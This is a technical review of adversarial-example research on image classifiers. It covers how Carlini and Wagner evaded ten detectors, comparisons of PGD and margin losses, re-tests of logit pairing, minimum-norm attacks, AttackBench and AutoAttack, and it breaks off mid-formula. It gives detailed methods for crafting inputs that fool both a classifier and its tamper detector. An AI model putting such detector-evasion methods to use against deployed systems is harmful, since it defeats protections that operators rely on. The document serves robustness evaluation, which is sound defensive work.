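A detector is a program that flags images that look tampered with, without needing to find the right label. The system can reject a flagged image or, as Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) suggest in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, ask a person to look at it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) evaded all ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose any. They used the L2 version of their attack and measured the attacker's difficulty as distortion, the average L2 length of the change to the image.

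### Where the ten designs look

Three detectors either add a second network or extend the classifier itself. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, retrained the classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples. Gong and colleagues trained a separate network to sort images into clean and adversarial. Metzen and colleagues attached a small detector network to an inner layer of the classifier.

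Another three use principal component analysis (PCA), which rewrites an image as a sum of fixed patterns, called components, ordered by how much the training images vary along each. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, looked for unusual activity in the last components. Bhagoji and colleagues classified images using only the first few. Li and Li applied PCA to the outputs of the classifier's inner layers.

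Two of the detectors compare distributions. Grosse and colleagues used a statistical test, maximum mean discrepancy, to check whether a whole batch of images comes from the same distribution as known clean ones. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, used the values in the network's last hidden layer to measure how densely the training images of the predicted class lie around an input.

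Feinman and colleagues also proposed a detector based on dropout, which switches off random neurons. The detector flags an image if the network's output varies a lot from one random selection to the next. Finally, Li and Li blurred each image with a 3 × 3 average before classifying it. Like Bhagoji's design, this one is meant to remove the effect of the attack rather than flag the image.

### Three levels of attacker knowledge

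A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that a detector exists and attacks only the classifier. This is the easiest test for a detector to pass, and any detector that fails it will also fail against better-informed attackers.

A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector's design and all its parameters, and looks for an image that fools both the classifier and the detector. This tests whether such an image exists close to the original, though the attack may fail to find one that does.

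A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's design and training method but has neither the trained detector nor its exact training data. Carlini and Wagner simulated this by splitting the training set in half. The attacker trains a copy of the defence on one half, attacks the copy, and tries the resulting adversarial examples on the defender's version, which was trained on the other half. The test is informative only if the zero-knowledge attack has failed and the perfect-knowledge attack has succeeded. If the zero-knowledge attack works, the attacker doesn't need the extra knowledge, and if the perfect-knowledge attack fails, the attacker can't succeed even with more of it.

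### What the unmodified attack got past

The table's middle columns give results for the zero-knowledge attacker. The last column gives results for the perfect-knowledge attacker, with distortion compared to that of an attack on an undefended network. A dash means Carlini and Wagner report no such test.

| Design | Unmodified attack, MNIST | Unmodified attack, CIFAR-10 | Attack aware of the defence |
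|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | 98.5% detected | 70% detected, 40% false alarms | Always succeeds; MNIST distortion 2.05 → 2.26 |
| Separate network | 98% detected | 70% detected, 40% false alarms | Always succeeds; MNIST distortion 2.05 → 2.31 |
| Network on an inner layer | – | 81% detected, 28% false alarms | Succeeds; CIFAR-10 distortion 0.169 → 0.227 |
| Last components of the image | Detects | No detectable difference | Succeeds |
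| First components only | – | – | Succeeds; less distortion than an ordinary convolutional network needs |
| Components of inner layers | 62% detected, 37% false alarms | 56% detected, 40% false alarms | – |
| Batch test | Fails with 100 images | Fails with 10,000 images | – |
| Density | Detects | Fails | Succeeds on MNIST; distortion 2.05 → 3.81 |
| Dropout | 75% detected | 95% detected | 98% success; MNIST distortion 2.05 → 3.68, CIFAR-10 about fivefold to 1.1 |
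| Blur | 80% of low-confidence examples neutralised | – | Succeeds with no extra distortion |

A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. If 100 of 10,000 incoming images were adversarial, Metzen's detector, at the rates in the table, would catch 81 of them and also flag about 2,770 clean images. The same detector had reached 99% on FGSM and JSMA examples, a contrast that Carlini and Wagner call stark. The gap from the original evaluation is smaller. On equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, the rates in the table amount to 76.5% accuracy, and Metzen and colleagues had claimed only "above 80%" for CIFAR-10 attacks that reduced the classifier's accuracy below 30%. Carlini and Wagner also found the detector very hard to train, so some of the remaining gap may come from their reimplementation.

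Hendrycks and Gimpel had reported that their PCA detector worked perfectly on MNIST, with every FGSM image more than ten billion standard deviations from the clean average. Carlini and Wagner traced this result to the border around the digits. MNIST's creators centred each digit in a larger frame, so the border pixels are nearly always zero. The last 74 of the 784 principal components mostly describe those pixels and account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. The detector divides each component by its usual spread, so even faint grey in a corner produces an enormous value. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border, and on them the detector could not tell images produced by the unmodified attack from clean ones.

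The density detector's failure on CIFAR-10 shows that a detector tested against one version of the Carlini-Wagner attack can still fail against another. Feinman and colleagues had included the attack in their evaluation, but only its L0 version, which lowered the density in 92.4% of cases, as their theory predicted. When Carlini and Wagner used the L2 version on a different network, the density was higher than for the original image 80% of the time. The L0 attack's changes to the images had an average L2 length of 2.70, more than ten times what the L2 attack typically needed on CIFAR-10.

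### One objective for classifier and detector

On MNIST, the extra class and the separate network both caught nearly all the adversarial examples from the unmodified attack. Carlini and Wagner got past the extra class simply by running their attack on the retrained network instead of the original one. The attack needed no other change because its margin loss already requires the target's logit to exceed every other logit, including the new "adversarial" one.

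A separate detector has its own output, so the attacker has to merge the two networks. Let Z_F(x)_i be the classifier's logits for its N classes, and let Z_D(x) be the detector's output, positive when it flags the image. Carlini and Wagner define a combined function G with N + 1 outputs:

G(x)_i = Z_F(x)_i for i ≤ N

G(x)_{N+1} = (Z_D(x) + 1) · max_j Z_F(x)_j

The attack then minimises the usual sum of distance and margin loss, with G in place of the classifier's logits:

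minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · max( max_{i≠t} G(x′)_i − G(x′)_t , −κ )

Suppose the classifier's logits are 8, 5 and 1. If the detector outputs 0.5, the extra entry is 1.5 × 8 = 12, the largest of the four, and G labels the image adversarial. If the detector outputs −0.5, the extra entry is 4 and G returns the classifier's label. This works only if the largest logit is positive. With κ = 0, the margin loss reaches zero only when the target class's entry is at least as large as those of the other classes and the detector, so a single search has to fool both the classifier and the detector.

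Carlini and Wagner chose this form because it is mostly linear in the logits, so a single weight c works throughout the search, as in the basic attack. With G, the attack always succeeded against Gong's detector and needed about 13% more distortion on MNIST. Against Metzen's detector, it needed 34% more distortion on CIFAR-10, but the changes were still invisible.

Hiding the parameters from the attacker did little to help. When the attacker had only a copy of Grosse's defence trained on other data, 98% of the examples still worked, the same share as without the defence. The distortion rose from 5.1 to 5.3.

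### Density and dropout, the costliest to evade

For the density detector, Carlini and Wagner added a separate penalty instead of merging two networks. Write K(x) for the density estimate and m for the median of −log K on the training images. The attack minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ( ℓ(x′) + max( −log K(x′) − m , 0 ) )

where ℓ is the original margin loss. The new term falls to zero once the image looks at least as typical as half of the training set. The search runs in two stages, first finding an ordinary adversarial example and then moving it until the detector accepts it, which allows a different c for each stage. On MNIST this raised the distortion by 86%, to 3.81, where people begin to notice the changes. An attacker who built the density estimate from just 5% of the training data did equally well.

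The dropout detector runs the network about 30 times with different neurons switched off and adds up the variances of the outputs:

U(x) = (average of ‖F_r(x)‖²) − ‖average of F_r(x)‖²

F_r(x) is the vector of class probabilities from one random run. If every run gives the same probabilities, U is zero. If half the runs give (1, 0) and the other half (0, 1), U is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The detector flags an image when U exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.02, it caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA examples on MNIST, with a false alarm rate below 1%.

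Carlini and Wagner first tried the combined function G again, replacing the detector's output with U minus the threshold. The detector still caught 60% of the resulting adversarial examples. Because U depends on probabilities rather than logits, its scale varies too much for any single value of c to work. An evaluator who stopped there would have overestimated the defence's robustness.

Their second attempt left U out of the objective. They drew K fixed networks, each with its own random set of disabled neurons, and minimised the distance plus c times the sum of their margin losses:

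ℓ′(x′) = Σ_{j=1..K} ℓ_{Z_j}(x′)

If many such networks give an image the target label, the next random one probably will too, so the outputs agree and U stays small. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed more distortion than any other attack, with an increase of about fivefold to 1.1, though Carlini and Wagner still describe the changes as imperceptible. On MNIST the distortion rose to 3.68. They call that the largest distortion for any of the defences, but they report a higher figure for the density detector.

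The attack is harder because it has to fool networks whose exact state the attacker can't predict, which is much like making examples that transfer to other networks. On MNIST, 90% of the examples worked on a network trained on different data, and 98% did with 15% more distortion. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken, and randomisation the most promising direction for further work.

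### Better search or a different goal

Several of the original papers with weak results tested on attacks other than FGSM. Hendrycks and Gimpel came closest to using FGSM alone, testing their PCA detector on FGSM and an iterated gradient attack. Grosse and colleagues added JSMA and attacks on other kinds of classifier, Metzen and colleagues added DeepFool, and Feinman and colleagues used four attacks. Li and Li tested their inner-layer detector on examples from L-BFGS, an early optimisation attack.

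A stronger search was enough to defeat several of the detectors. The unmodified Carlini-Wagner attack defeated the batch test and both inner-layer detectors, and it defeated the PCA and density detectors on CIFAR-10. Grosse and colleagues had already attacked their own retrained network with full access to it. In their tests, FGSM almost never succeeded and JSMA succeeded 16% of the time, whereas the Carlini-Wagner attack on such a network always succeeded.

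The separate network on MNIST and the dropout detector withstood most of the unmodified attack's examples, and for these the attacker had to change what the search was looking for. Running more steps or restarts against the classifier alone would not have told the attack anything about the detector. Conversely, a changed goal can work without the Carlini-Wagner optimiser. Metzen and colleagues had themselves tried gradient-sign steps, the kind PGD takes, that mixed the classifier's gradient with the detector's:

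step = α · [ (1 − σ) · sign(∇J_cls) + σ · sign(∇J_det) ]

J_cls and J_det are the two networks' losses, and σ sets the weight given to evading the detector. With σ at 0.3 or 0.4 and no pixel changed by more than 1/255, the detector did little better than guessing, and the classifier's accuracy fell below 30%. Carlini and Wagner ran no such PGD-style attack for comparison, so we can't tell from their study how much of their success against detectors depended on their optimiser.

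An attack that takes the detector into account can also fail because it is badly built. Hendrycks and Gimpel added a condition to their loss that kept the last principal components within the normal range, and found no adversarial MNIST digits. Carlini and Wagner restricted the changes to the earlier components, and the detector missed the resulting adversarial examples.

### Recommendations and replies

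Carlini and Wagner ask anyone proposing a defence to test it with a strong iterative attack, and then to show that an attacker who knows the defence also fails. For the second test, they recommend minimising a differentiable function that is smallest when an image fools the classifier and passes the detector. They want papers to report true and false positive rates, including the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate, and to test on datasets besides MNIST. They also ask researchers to release source code, since they had to reimplement seven of the ten defences.

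False alarms remain a practical problem for detectors. In a physics application, *Shapes are not enough* (2026) reports a detector that passes only about 80% of clean events at strict thresholds.

Grosse and colleagues conceded in a footnote to a later version of their paper that optimisation-based attacks defeat their approach, though these attacks require more computation. They had presented the batch test more as a way to study adversarial examples than as a defence. Hendrycks and Gimpel had warned from the start that new attacks might bypass each of their detectors, and proposed combining several so that the attacker would have to make more conspicuous changes. Carlini and Wagner did not test such combinations.

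Metzen and colleagues also trained a stronger detector against their own combined attack, generating new examples at every step. Its accuracy stayed above 70% for every σ, compared with 50% for guessing, but it faced only the type of attack it had trained on. Carlini and Wagner describe only a detector trained on a fixed set of examples, so their result doesn't cover this stronger version. Later papers continued to claim detection against informed attackers. For example, *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection* (2020) trains the classifier itself to keep clean and adversarial inputs apart in its inner layers.

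## Whether Carlini-Wagner beats a well-run PGD on adversarially trained networks

Carlini and Wagner's attack did well against distilled networks, whose saturated softmax hides the gradient, and against detectors, which an attacker has to fool along with the classifier. Adversarial training normally creates neither obstacle, so both PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack can follow the network's gradients, and comparing them shows which searches better. On the best-known adversarially trained networks, PGD with cross-entropy found slightly more errors than PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss. Adversarial logit pairing, a defence that looked strong on ImageNet in 2018, failed against ordinary PGD run for more steps.

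### Two losses on the same networks

Mądry and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with both losses. The table gives the networks' accuracy under attacks that had full access to the network and stayed within an L-infinity ball. A dash means they report no such run.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
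| PGD, cross-entropy, 7 steps | – | 50.0% |
| PGD, cross-entropy, 20 steps | – | 45.8% |
| PGD, cross-entropy, 40 steps | 93.2% | – |
| PGD, cross-entropy, 100 steps | 91.8% | – |
| PGD, cross-entropy, 40 steps, 20 random starts | 90.4% | – |
| PGD, cross-entropy, 100 steps, 20 random starts | 89.3% | – |
| PGD, margin loss, 30 steps | – | 46.8% |
| PGD, margin loss, 40 steps | 94.0% | – |
| PGD, margin loss with κ = 50, 40 steps | 93.9% | – |

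The original tables label the margin-loss rows "CW" and "CW+", which is easy to misread because Mądry and colleagues took only the loss function from Carlini and Wagner. They optimised it with PGD inside the fixed ball, without searching for the smallest change. In tables of robust accuracy at a fixed L-infinity radius, "CW" usually means this hybrid. The original L2 attack returns a distance for each image, so its results don't fit in such a table.

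The margin loss gave a weaker attack than cross-entropy on both networks. On MNIST, with 40 steps and one start each, accuracy was 0.8 points higher under the margin loss, or about 80 of the 10,000 test images. On CIFAR-10 it was one point higher, even though the margin-loss attack took ten more steps. Steps and restarts mattered more than the choice of loss. Going from 40 steps and one start to 100 steps and 20 starts lowered MNIST accuracy by 3.9 points, almost five times the difference from changing the loss.

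These results don't settle which loss is better at full strength, because the margin loss was never run with 100 steps and 20 starts. The table also reports each attack separately. If the two losses fail on different images, counting an image as robust only when both fail would give a lower accuracy than either alone. Two networks are also a small sample, and the AutoAttack paper later compared three losses on 43 models.

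Mądry and colleagues also tested how well the attacks transfer. They generated CIFAR-10 examples on an independently trained copy of the network and tried them on the original. The original's accuracy was 64.2% on examples from seven steps of cross-entropy PGD and 78.7% on examples from 30 steps with the margin loss. One likely reason is that examples made at κ = 0 only just cross the copy's decision boundary. On MNIST, raising κ to 50 lowered accuracy under transfer from 97.0% to 96.4%, but cross-entropy PGD with the same number of steps lowered it further, to 96.0%.

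### Logit pairing and an attack that stopped early

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, set out to bring adversarial training to ImageNet, where earlier defences had error rates of about 99% against strong multi-step attacks. They trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial images and added a penalty for each pair of a clean image x_i and its adversarial version x̃_i:

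J + λ · (1/m) · Σ_i L( f(x_i), f(x̃_i) )

J is the usual training loss, m is the number of pairs in the batch, f(x) is the vector of logits, L is an L2 loss on the difference between two logit vectors, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a network gives logits of 8, 1 and 0 for a clean image and 3, 1 and 0 for its adversarial version. It labels both correctly, so ordinary adversarial training has little left to correct. But the squared difference between the logit vectors is 25, so logit pairing keeps pulling them together. Kannan and colleagues hoped this would teach the network better internal representations.

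On ImageNet, the accuracy Kannan and colleagues measured against attackers with full access rose from 3.9% with adversarial training alone to 27.9% with logit pairing. An undefended network scored 0.7%. These figures are the worst results from a suite of eight attacks, none of which ran for more than ten steps. Each step moved a pixel by at most 2/255, so ten steps could move it at most 20/255, while the allowed range at ε = 16/255 is 32/255 wide. All eight attacks were targeted, because an untargeted attack may only confuse two similar dog breeds, but resisting targeted attacks is easier than resisting attacks that accept any wrong label.

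Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, first ran the evaluation code released by Kannan and colleagues and found that accuracy dropped sharply when they raised the number of PGD steps from the default 20 to 100. They then wrote their own standard PGD and ran it for up to 1,000 steps or until it converged. At the same ε of 16/255, their targeted attack produced the chosen wrong label for 98.6% of images and reduced accuracy to 0.6%. An untargeted attack reduced it to 0.1%. The undefended network also had roughly 0% accuracy at this radius, so the defence made the attack take more work but added almost no robustness.

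Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around individual test images and found that logit pairing sometimes made the loss surface bumpier and lower near the original image. An attack then needs more steps to reach the same result. They also pointed out that logit pairing's training objective differs from the one Mądry and colleagues proposed, because it includes the loss on clean images and uses targeted adversarial examples instead of worst-case ones.

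The 27.9% and 0.6% figures come from different networks. Kannan and colleagues accepted the new result for the model they had released, but told Engstrom and colleagues that the figures in their own paper came from models they had not released. That paper describes an Inception network, whereas Engstrom and colleagues attacked a residual network. Their result refutes the released defence, but we can't tell how the original networks would have fared against a 1,000-step attack.

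### Step size and random starts

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, filled part of this gap by testing more variants on smaller datasets. Besides adversarial logit pairing, they examined two methods from Kannan and colleagues' paper that take less compute and use no adversarial examples. Clean logit pairing pulls together the logits of randomly chosen clean images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. Kannan's team had released no models for either, so Mosbach and colleagues trained their own.

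They varied PGD's step size, number of steps and number of random starts, and measured accuracy on 1,000 images. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, the default attack took 40 steps of 2.55/255 and the longer one took 200 steps of 50/255, from up to 10,000 starts. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, ε was 16/255. The default attack took 10 steps of 2/255 and the longer one took 400 steps of 4/255, from up to 100 starts. The Tiny ImageNet attacks were targeted.

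| Dataset and training method | Default PGD | Longer PGD, one start | Longer PGD, many starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training with logit pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
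| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, released logit-pairing model | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |

Default PGD ranks several of these networks in the wrong order. On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing leads adversarial training by 11 points under the default attack but trails it by 5 under the strongest. The released logit-pairing model on Tiny ImageNet goes from 6.3 points ahead to 12.7 behind. On MNIST, adding logit pairing to adversarial training appears to raise accuracy by 1.4 points under the default attack but lowers it by 2.3 under the strongest. Other combinations kept a small advantage under the strongest attack. For CIFAR-10 networks trained on half clean and half adversarial images, logit pairing raised accuracy from 7.3% to 10.5%. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the gain was real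 robustness or whether the loss surface was just still hard to search.

The value of many starts depends on how often a single run succeeds. If one run in a thousand finds an error, 20 runs will all miss it 98% of the time, while 10,000 runs will all miss it less than once in 20,000 trials. Mosbach and colleagues found such MNIST images when they attacked the clean-pairing network. The final losses of 10,000 runs differed widely, and for some images only a few starting points led to a loss above 2.30, the level that guarantees a wrong label with ten classes. The tight clustering of losses that Mądry and colleagues cited in support of PGD therefore doesn't occur with every training method.

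Ten thousand starts of 200 steps take two million gradient computations for each image that survives to the end. SPSA, which estimates the slope of the loss from the network's outputs at random nearby points, gave a possible sign of masked gradients with less computation. With a single start, it left the logit-squeezing network on MNIST with 54.1% accuracy, compared with 70.6% under default PGD. But SPSA also beat default PGD on every other defended network in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 tests, including those with plain adversarial training. It had more steps, so its better results are as much evidence of weak default settings as of masked gradients.

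A loss curve that levels off is weak evidence that an attack has worked. In Durgule's small Fashion-MNIST experiment, the loss flattened within 20 steps on all the networks. The average curves looked similar for adversarially trained networks with very different robust accuracies, and the step at which each image was first misclassified distinguished these networks better. A curve can also flatten because the attack is stuck at a low local maximum. Mosbach and colleagues therefore recommend an exhaustive search over PGD's settings with many random starts.

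Neither re-test of logit pairing included the Carlini-Wagner attack. It might well have broken these networks too, perhaps in fewer steps, but it wasn't needed to disprove the published claim. Kannan and colleagues had cited Mądry and colleagues' conjecture about first-order attacks. That conjecture assumes that PGD gets close to the highest loss in the ball, and ten steps were too few for that.

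### Faster searches for the smallest change

For L2 distances, the original Carlini-Wagner attack remained the standard into 2018. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, called it the most effective white-box attack then available for this distance and tried to match it with less computation. Much of the Carlini-Wagner attack's computation goes into searching for the weight c, because each value tried requires a full optimisation.

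Their attack, DDN, doesn't need c because it handles the direction of the change and its length separately. At each step it moves along the gradient and then rescales the whole change to a set length. If the current image is misclassified, the next length is slightly shorter, and otherwise it is slightly longer. Suppose the label changes at a distance of 0.5 in some direction. Starting from 0.6, the length shrinks until it drops below 0.5 and then hovers around that value, and the attack keeps the shortest change that worked. Rony and colleagues report L2 distances comparable to those of the best existing attacks with as few as 100 steps, which made such attacks fast enough to use in adversarial training.

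Pintor (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extended the idea to L0, L1 (the sum of all the changes) and L-infinity. *HO-FMN* (2024) describes the attack, FMN, as alternating between two steps. One adjusts the radius ε, reducing it while the image still fools the network, and the other changes the image within that radius to push it towards a wrong label. The radius starts at infinity so that it doesn't restrict the early search. Pintor reports smaller changes and faster convergence than earlier attacks for L0, L1 and L-infinity, and results comparable to the best for L2.

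FMN is close to PGD with a changing radius. Its inner step searches for the most confident error inside a ball, as PGD does, and only the adjustment of the radius makes it a search for the smallest change that causes an error.

### Equal budgets in AttackBench

New attacks usually look better than old ones in the papers that introduce them, partly because each paper chooses its own models, settings and number of steps. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 20 attacks in 102 implementations, taken from six public libraries and the original code. Each attack could make at most 2,000 passes through the network per image, forward and backward combined, which allows about 1,000 gradient steps.

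Their score measures how close an attack comes to the best changes that anyone's attack found. For each image they record the smallest successful change across all the attacks, and from these they draw a curve of robust accuracy against ε. Each attack has a curve of its own, which can only lie on or above this one. The score compares the areas under the two curves:

optimality = (ρ · ε₀ − A_attack) / (ρ · ε₀ − A_best)

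Here ρ is the accuracy on clean images, ε₀ is the radius at which the best curve reaches zero, and A is the area under a curve from 0 to ε₀. For example, if the smallest known changes for two correctly classified images are 0.2 and 1.0, then ε₀ is 1.0 and A_best is 0.6. An attack that finds changes of 0.4 and 1.0 has an area of 0.7 and scores 0.3/0.4, or 75%. A score of 100% means only that no other attack in the pool did better on any image.

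PGD works at a fixed radius, so it has to be adapted for this comparison. Cinà and colleagues ran it at ten radii, with about 100 steps at each, doubling or halving ε at first and then narrowing it down. The Carlini-Wagner attack's whole search for c had to fit into the same 2,000 passes, although most implementations default to 10,000 steps for each value of c.

The next table lists L2 scores on five CIFAR-10 networks. Since the libraries differ so much, it includes the best and worst implementations of Carlini-Wagner, but only the best of PGD and DDN.

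| Network | Carlini-Wagner, best | Carlini-Wagner, worst | PGD, best | DDN, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.0 | 65.3 | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| Certified training | 60.3 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 88.7 |
| Confidence-calibrated adversarial training | 95.2 | 44.8 | 87.3 | 98.0 |
| k-winners-take-all, which obscures gradients | 79.0 | 58.0 | 80.3 | 83.2 |
| Adversarial training with data augmentation | 95.5 | 68.8 | 94.9 | 96.6 |

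Of the five networks, Carlini-Wagner beats plain PGD on the two that were adversarially trained, by 8 points on one and less than a point on the other. PGD beats Carlini-Wagner on the other three, and DDN beats both attacks on all five. Averaged over the networks, DDN and APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, tie for first place for L2 at 92.9%. Carlini-Wagner is not among the top five for any distance.

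The L-infinity version of Carlini-Wagner does much worse. Its best implementation scored 77.0 on the certified network, against 95.0 for the best plain PGD. The scores were 61.7 against 97.3 on the confidence-calibrated network and 81.4 against 86.6 on k-winners-take-all. One implementation averaged 62.5, just below the 62.9 of FGSM, the single-step attack. This kind of weakness can't be seen in success rates. Another implementation fooled the confidence-calibrated network on every image but had an optimality of 0.6%, because nearly all of its changes were far larger than necessary.

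The choice of library mattered more than the choice between Carlini-Wagner and PGD. The best and worst L2 versions of Carlini-Wagner differed by 16 to 50 points on the same network, and PGD varied just as much, from 29.4 to 94.9 on the last network in the table. Cinà and colleagues traced some of these gaps to the code. One library computes the gradients of the two logits in the margin loss separately, so it needs two backward passes instead of one. On the undefended network, its Carlini-Wagner attack used up its budget after about 475 forward passes, compared with 999 in another library. One implementation of APGD restarts five times by default instead of once, and its L1 score on CIFAR-10 was about 26%, compared with 90.9% for the original code. Other implementations crashed. When "CW" fails against a defence, the result may therefore reflect the software package more than the defence.

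Cinà and colleagues also looked for features that the leading attacks share. Nearly all of them normalise the gradient, so that its size doesn't determine the size of the step, and all the first-placed ones reduce the step size as they go. The Carlini-Wagner attack leaves the step size to the Adam optimiser, which few of the leading attacks use. But it wasn't designed for the benchmark's limited budget, which puts it at a disadvantage, and with ten times as many steps it might catch up on some networks. The benchmark compares how far attacks get with the computing time most people have.

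By 2026 some comparisons had dropped Carlini-Wagner. Scionis and colleagues pooled seven minimum-norm attacks, including DDN and FMN but not Carlini-Wagner, and used a greedy procedure to select the combination that achieved the most per pass through the network. They also turned APGD into a minimum-norm attack by shrinking its radius after each success and enlarging it otherwise. The procedure selected this modified APGD for L1, L2 and L-infinity. It left out DDN for L2 because other attacks achieved more with the same number of passes.

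They then compared the selected combinations with AutoAttack on 13 networks not used in the selection. For L2, the combinations averaged 99.6% optimality at their largest budget, and AutoAttack averaged 97.1%. For L-infinity, the averages were 99.6% and 99.2%. So searching directly for the smallest change helped mainly with L2 and hardly at all with L-infinity, the distance on which most adversarially trained networks are compared. The comparison somewhat favours the new combinations, because optimality is measured against the best results from their own pool and AutoAttack's curve is interpolated between about ten radii.

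### When the original attack is worth running

The original Carlini-Wagner attack is nearly redundant for testing an L-infinity claim about an adversarially trained network. An evaluator learns more from the same computing time by running PGD to convergence, from several starts and with both losses. If a paper reports only ten or twenty PGD steps from one start, adding a row labelled "CW" with equally few steps does not make the test adequate.

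L2 claims are different. Mądry and colleagues reported that their MNIST network, trained against L-infinity changes, kept quite good accuracy for L2 changes of length 4.5, but they tested this only with PGD, at a series of radii. A length of 4.5 is large. Carlini and Wagner needed an average of 1.76 on ordinary MNIST networks, and Mądry and colleagues note that changes of length 4.5 could confuse a person. A minimum-norm attack is the natural check on such a result, and DDN or FMN will usually be faster than Carlini-Wagner. Carlini-Wagner remains useful as a second check with a different optimiser, and for comparison with older papers that report Carlini-Wagner distances.

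When the softmax is saturated, the useful part of Carlini-Wagner is its loss, which an evaluator can use in PGD. Other kinds of masking need a different remedy. The k-winners-take-all network keeps only the strongest activations in each layer, so its output jumps as the image changes, and computing the loss before the softmax does not smooth out those jumps. In AttackBench, the best L2 version of Carlini-Wagner scored 79.0 on this network, while APGD scored 95.8.

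## AutoAttack and the re-evaluation of published defences

AutoAttack is a suite of four attacks with fixed settings, so an evaluator has nothing to tune. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced it in 2020 in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. By then, several defences had looked robust only because their designers had run PGD with too few steps, a poor step size or an unsuitable loss. Croce and Hein tested 49 published networks and, for all but one, measured a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The suite has since become the field's default test.

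### The 2019 checklist

Before AutoAttack, the main remedy for weak evaluations was advice on how to run better ones. The 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues include a checklist for evaluating a defence. Its most important items are to state a precise threat model, use adaptive attacks, report accuracy on clean images and the settings of every attack, plot attack success against the size of the perturbation, and release the code and trained models.

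The checklist also recommends at least one attack that uses no gradients, one that uses only the predicted label, and one that transfers examples from a similar network, because running several near-identical gradient attacks adds little. Evaluators should average over the randomness of a randomised defence and find a differentiable substitute for any part that blocks gradients. They should check that each attack has converged, try both targeted and untargeted versions, and combine the results image by image. Authors who claim general robustness should also test more than one threat model.

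Most of these items require judgement. An evaluator who knows that the step size matters still has to pick one, and an author has little incentive to keep searching once the defence has survived a reasonable attempt to break it. Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow the guidelines could report robustness scores that were far too high. They blamed the lack of a procedure that works on new defences without retuning.

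### Auto-PGD and its shrinking steps

Two of the suite's four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which sets its own step size. To show why step size matters, Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps on four adversarially trained networks, with seven fixed step sizes between ε/100 and 2ε. The loss levelled off after a few steps with all but the smallest sizes, which did no better in the end. A 1,000-step PGD attack reported in a paper may therefore have stopped making progress after 20 steps.

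Auto-PGD begins with steps of 2ε, the full width of a pixel's allowed range, and takes smaller steps when progress slows.

1. Take a gradient step and project it back into the ball, as in PGD. Move three quarters of the way to that point, then add a quarter of the previous move as momentum.
2. At fixed checkpoints, halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
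3. Also halve it if the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since.
4. After halving, return to the point with the highest loss so far and continue from there.

The rule in step 3 catches runs that cycle without improving. An attack whose objective rises slightly on three steps and loses those gains on the fourth would otherwise pass the 75% test indefinitely.

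With a budget of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At ε = 8/255, the attack starts with steps of 16/255. If at least 17 of the first 22 steps raise the loss and the rule in step 3 doesn't apply, it keeps that size. Otherwise it returns to its best point and continues with steps of 8/255. The number of steps is the only setting left to the user, and the checkpoints scale with it, so a run of 1,000 steps takes 220 steps before it can first halve the step size. The loss then rises more slowly than in a short run but ends higher.

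### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

One version of Auto-PGD maximises cross-entropy, whose gradient can vanish when the logits are large, as it did on distilled networks. The other uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss:

DLR = −( z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i ) / ( z_π1 − z_π3 )

Here y is the true class, and z_π1 and z_π3 are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator is the gap used in the Carlini-Wagner margin loss, and dividing it by the gap between z_π1 and z_π3 removes the scale. The distilled network from the earlier example, with logits of 130, 10 and −20 and the first class correct, has a DLR loss of −120/150, or −0.8. Dividing all its logits by 100 gives −1.2/1.5, which is still −0.8, whereas the margin loss shrinks a hundredfold. Adding a constant to every logit also leaves the DLR loss unchanged. The DLR loss therefore depends only on the relative spacing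 of the logits, so a defence can't distort it by rescaling them.

The loss is between −1 and 0 when the network classifies an image correctly and positive when it misclassifies it. The denominator uses the third-largest logit because, with the second-largest, the loss would equal −1 for every correctly classified image and its gradient would be zero. Using the third-largest also steers the attack towards points where the second-largest logit is close to the true class's logit and the third-largest is lower.

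AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class t:

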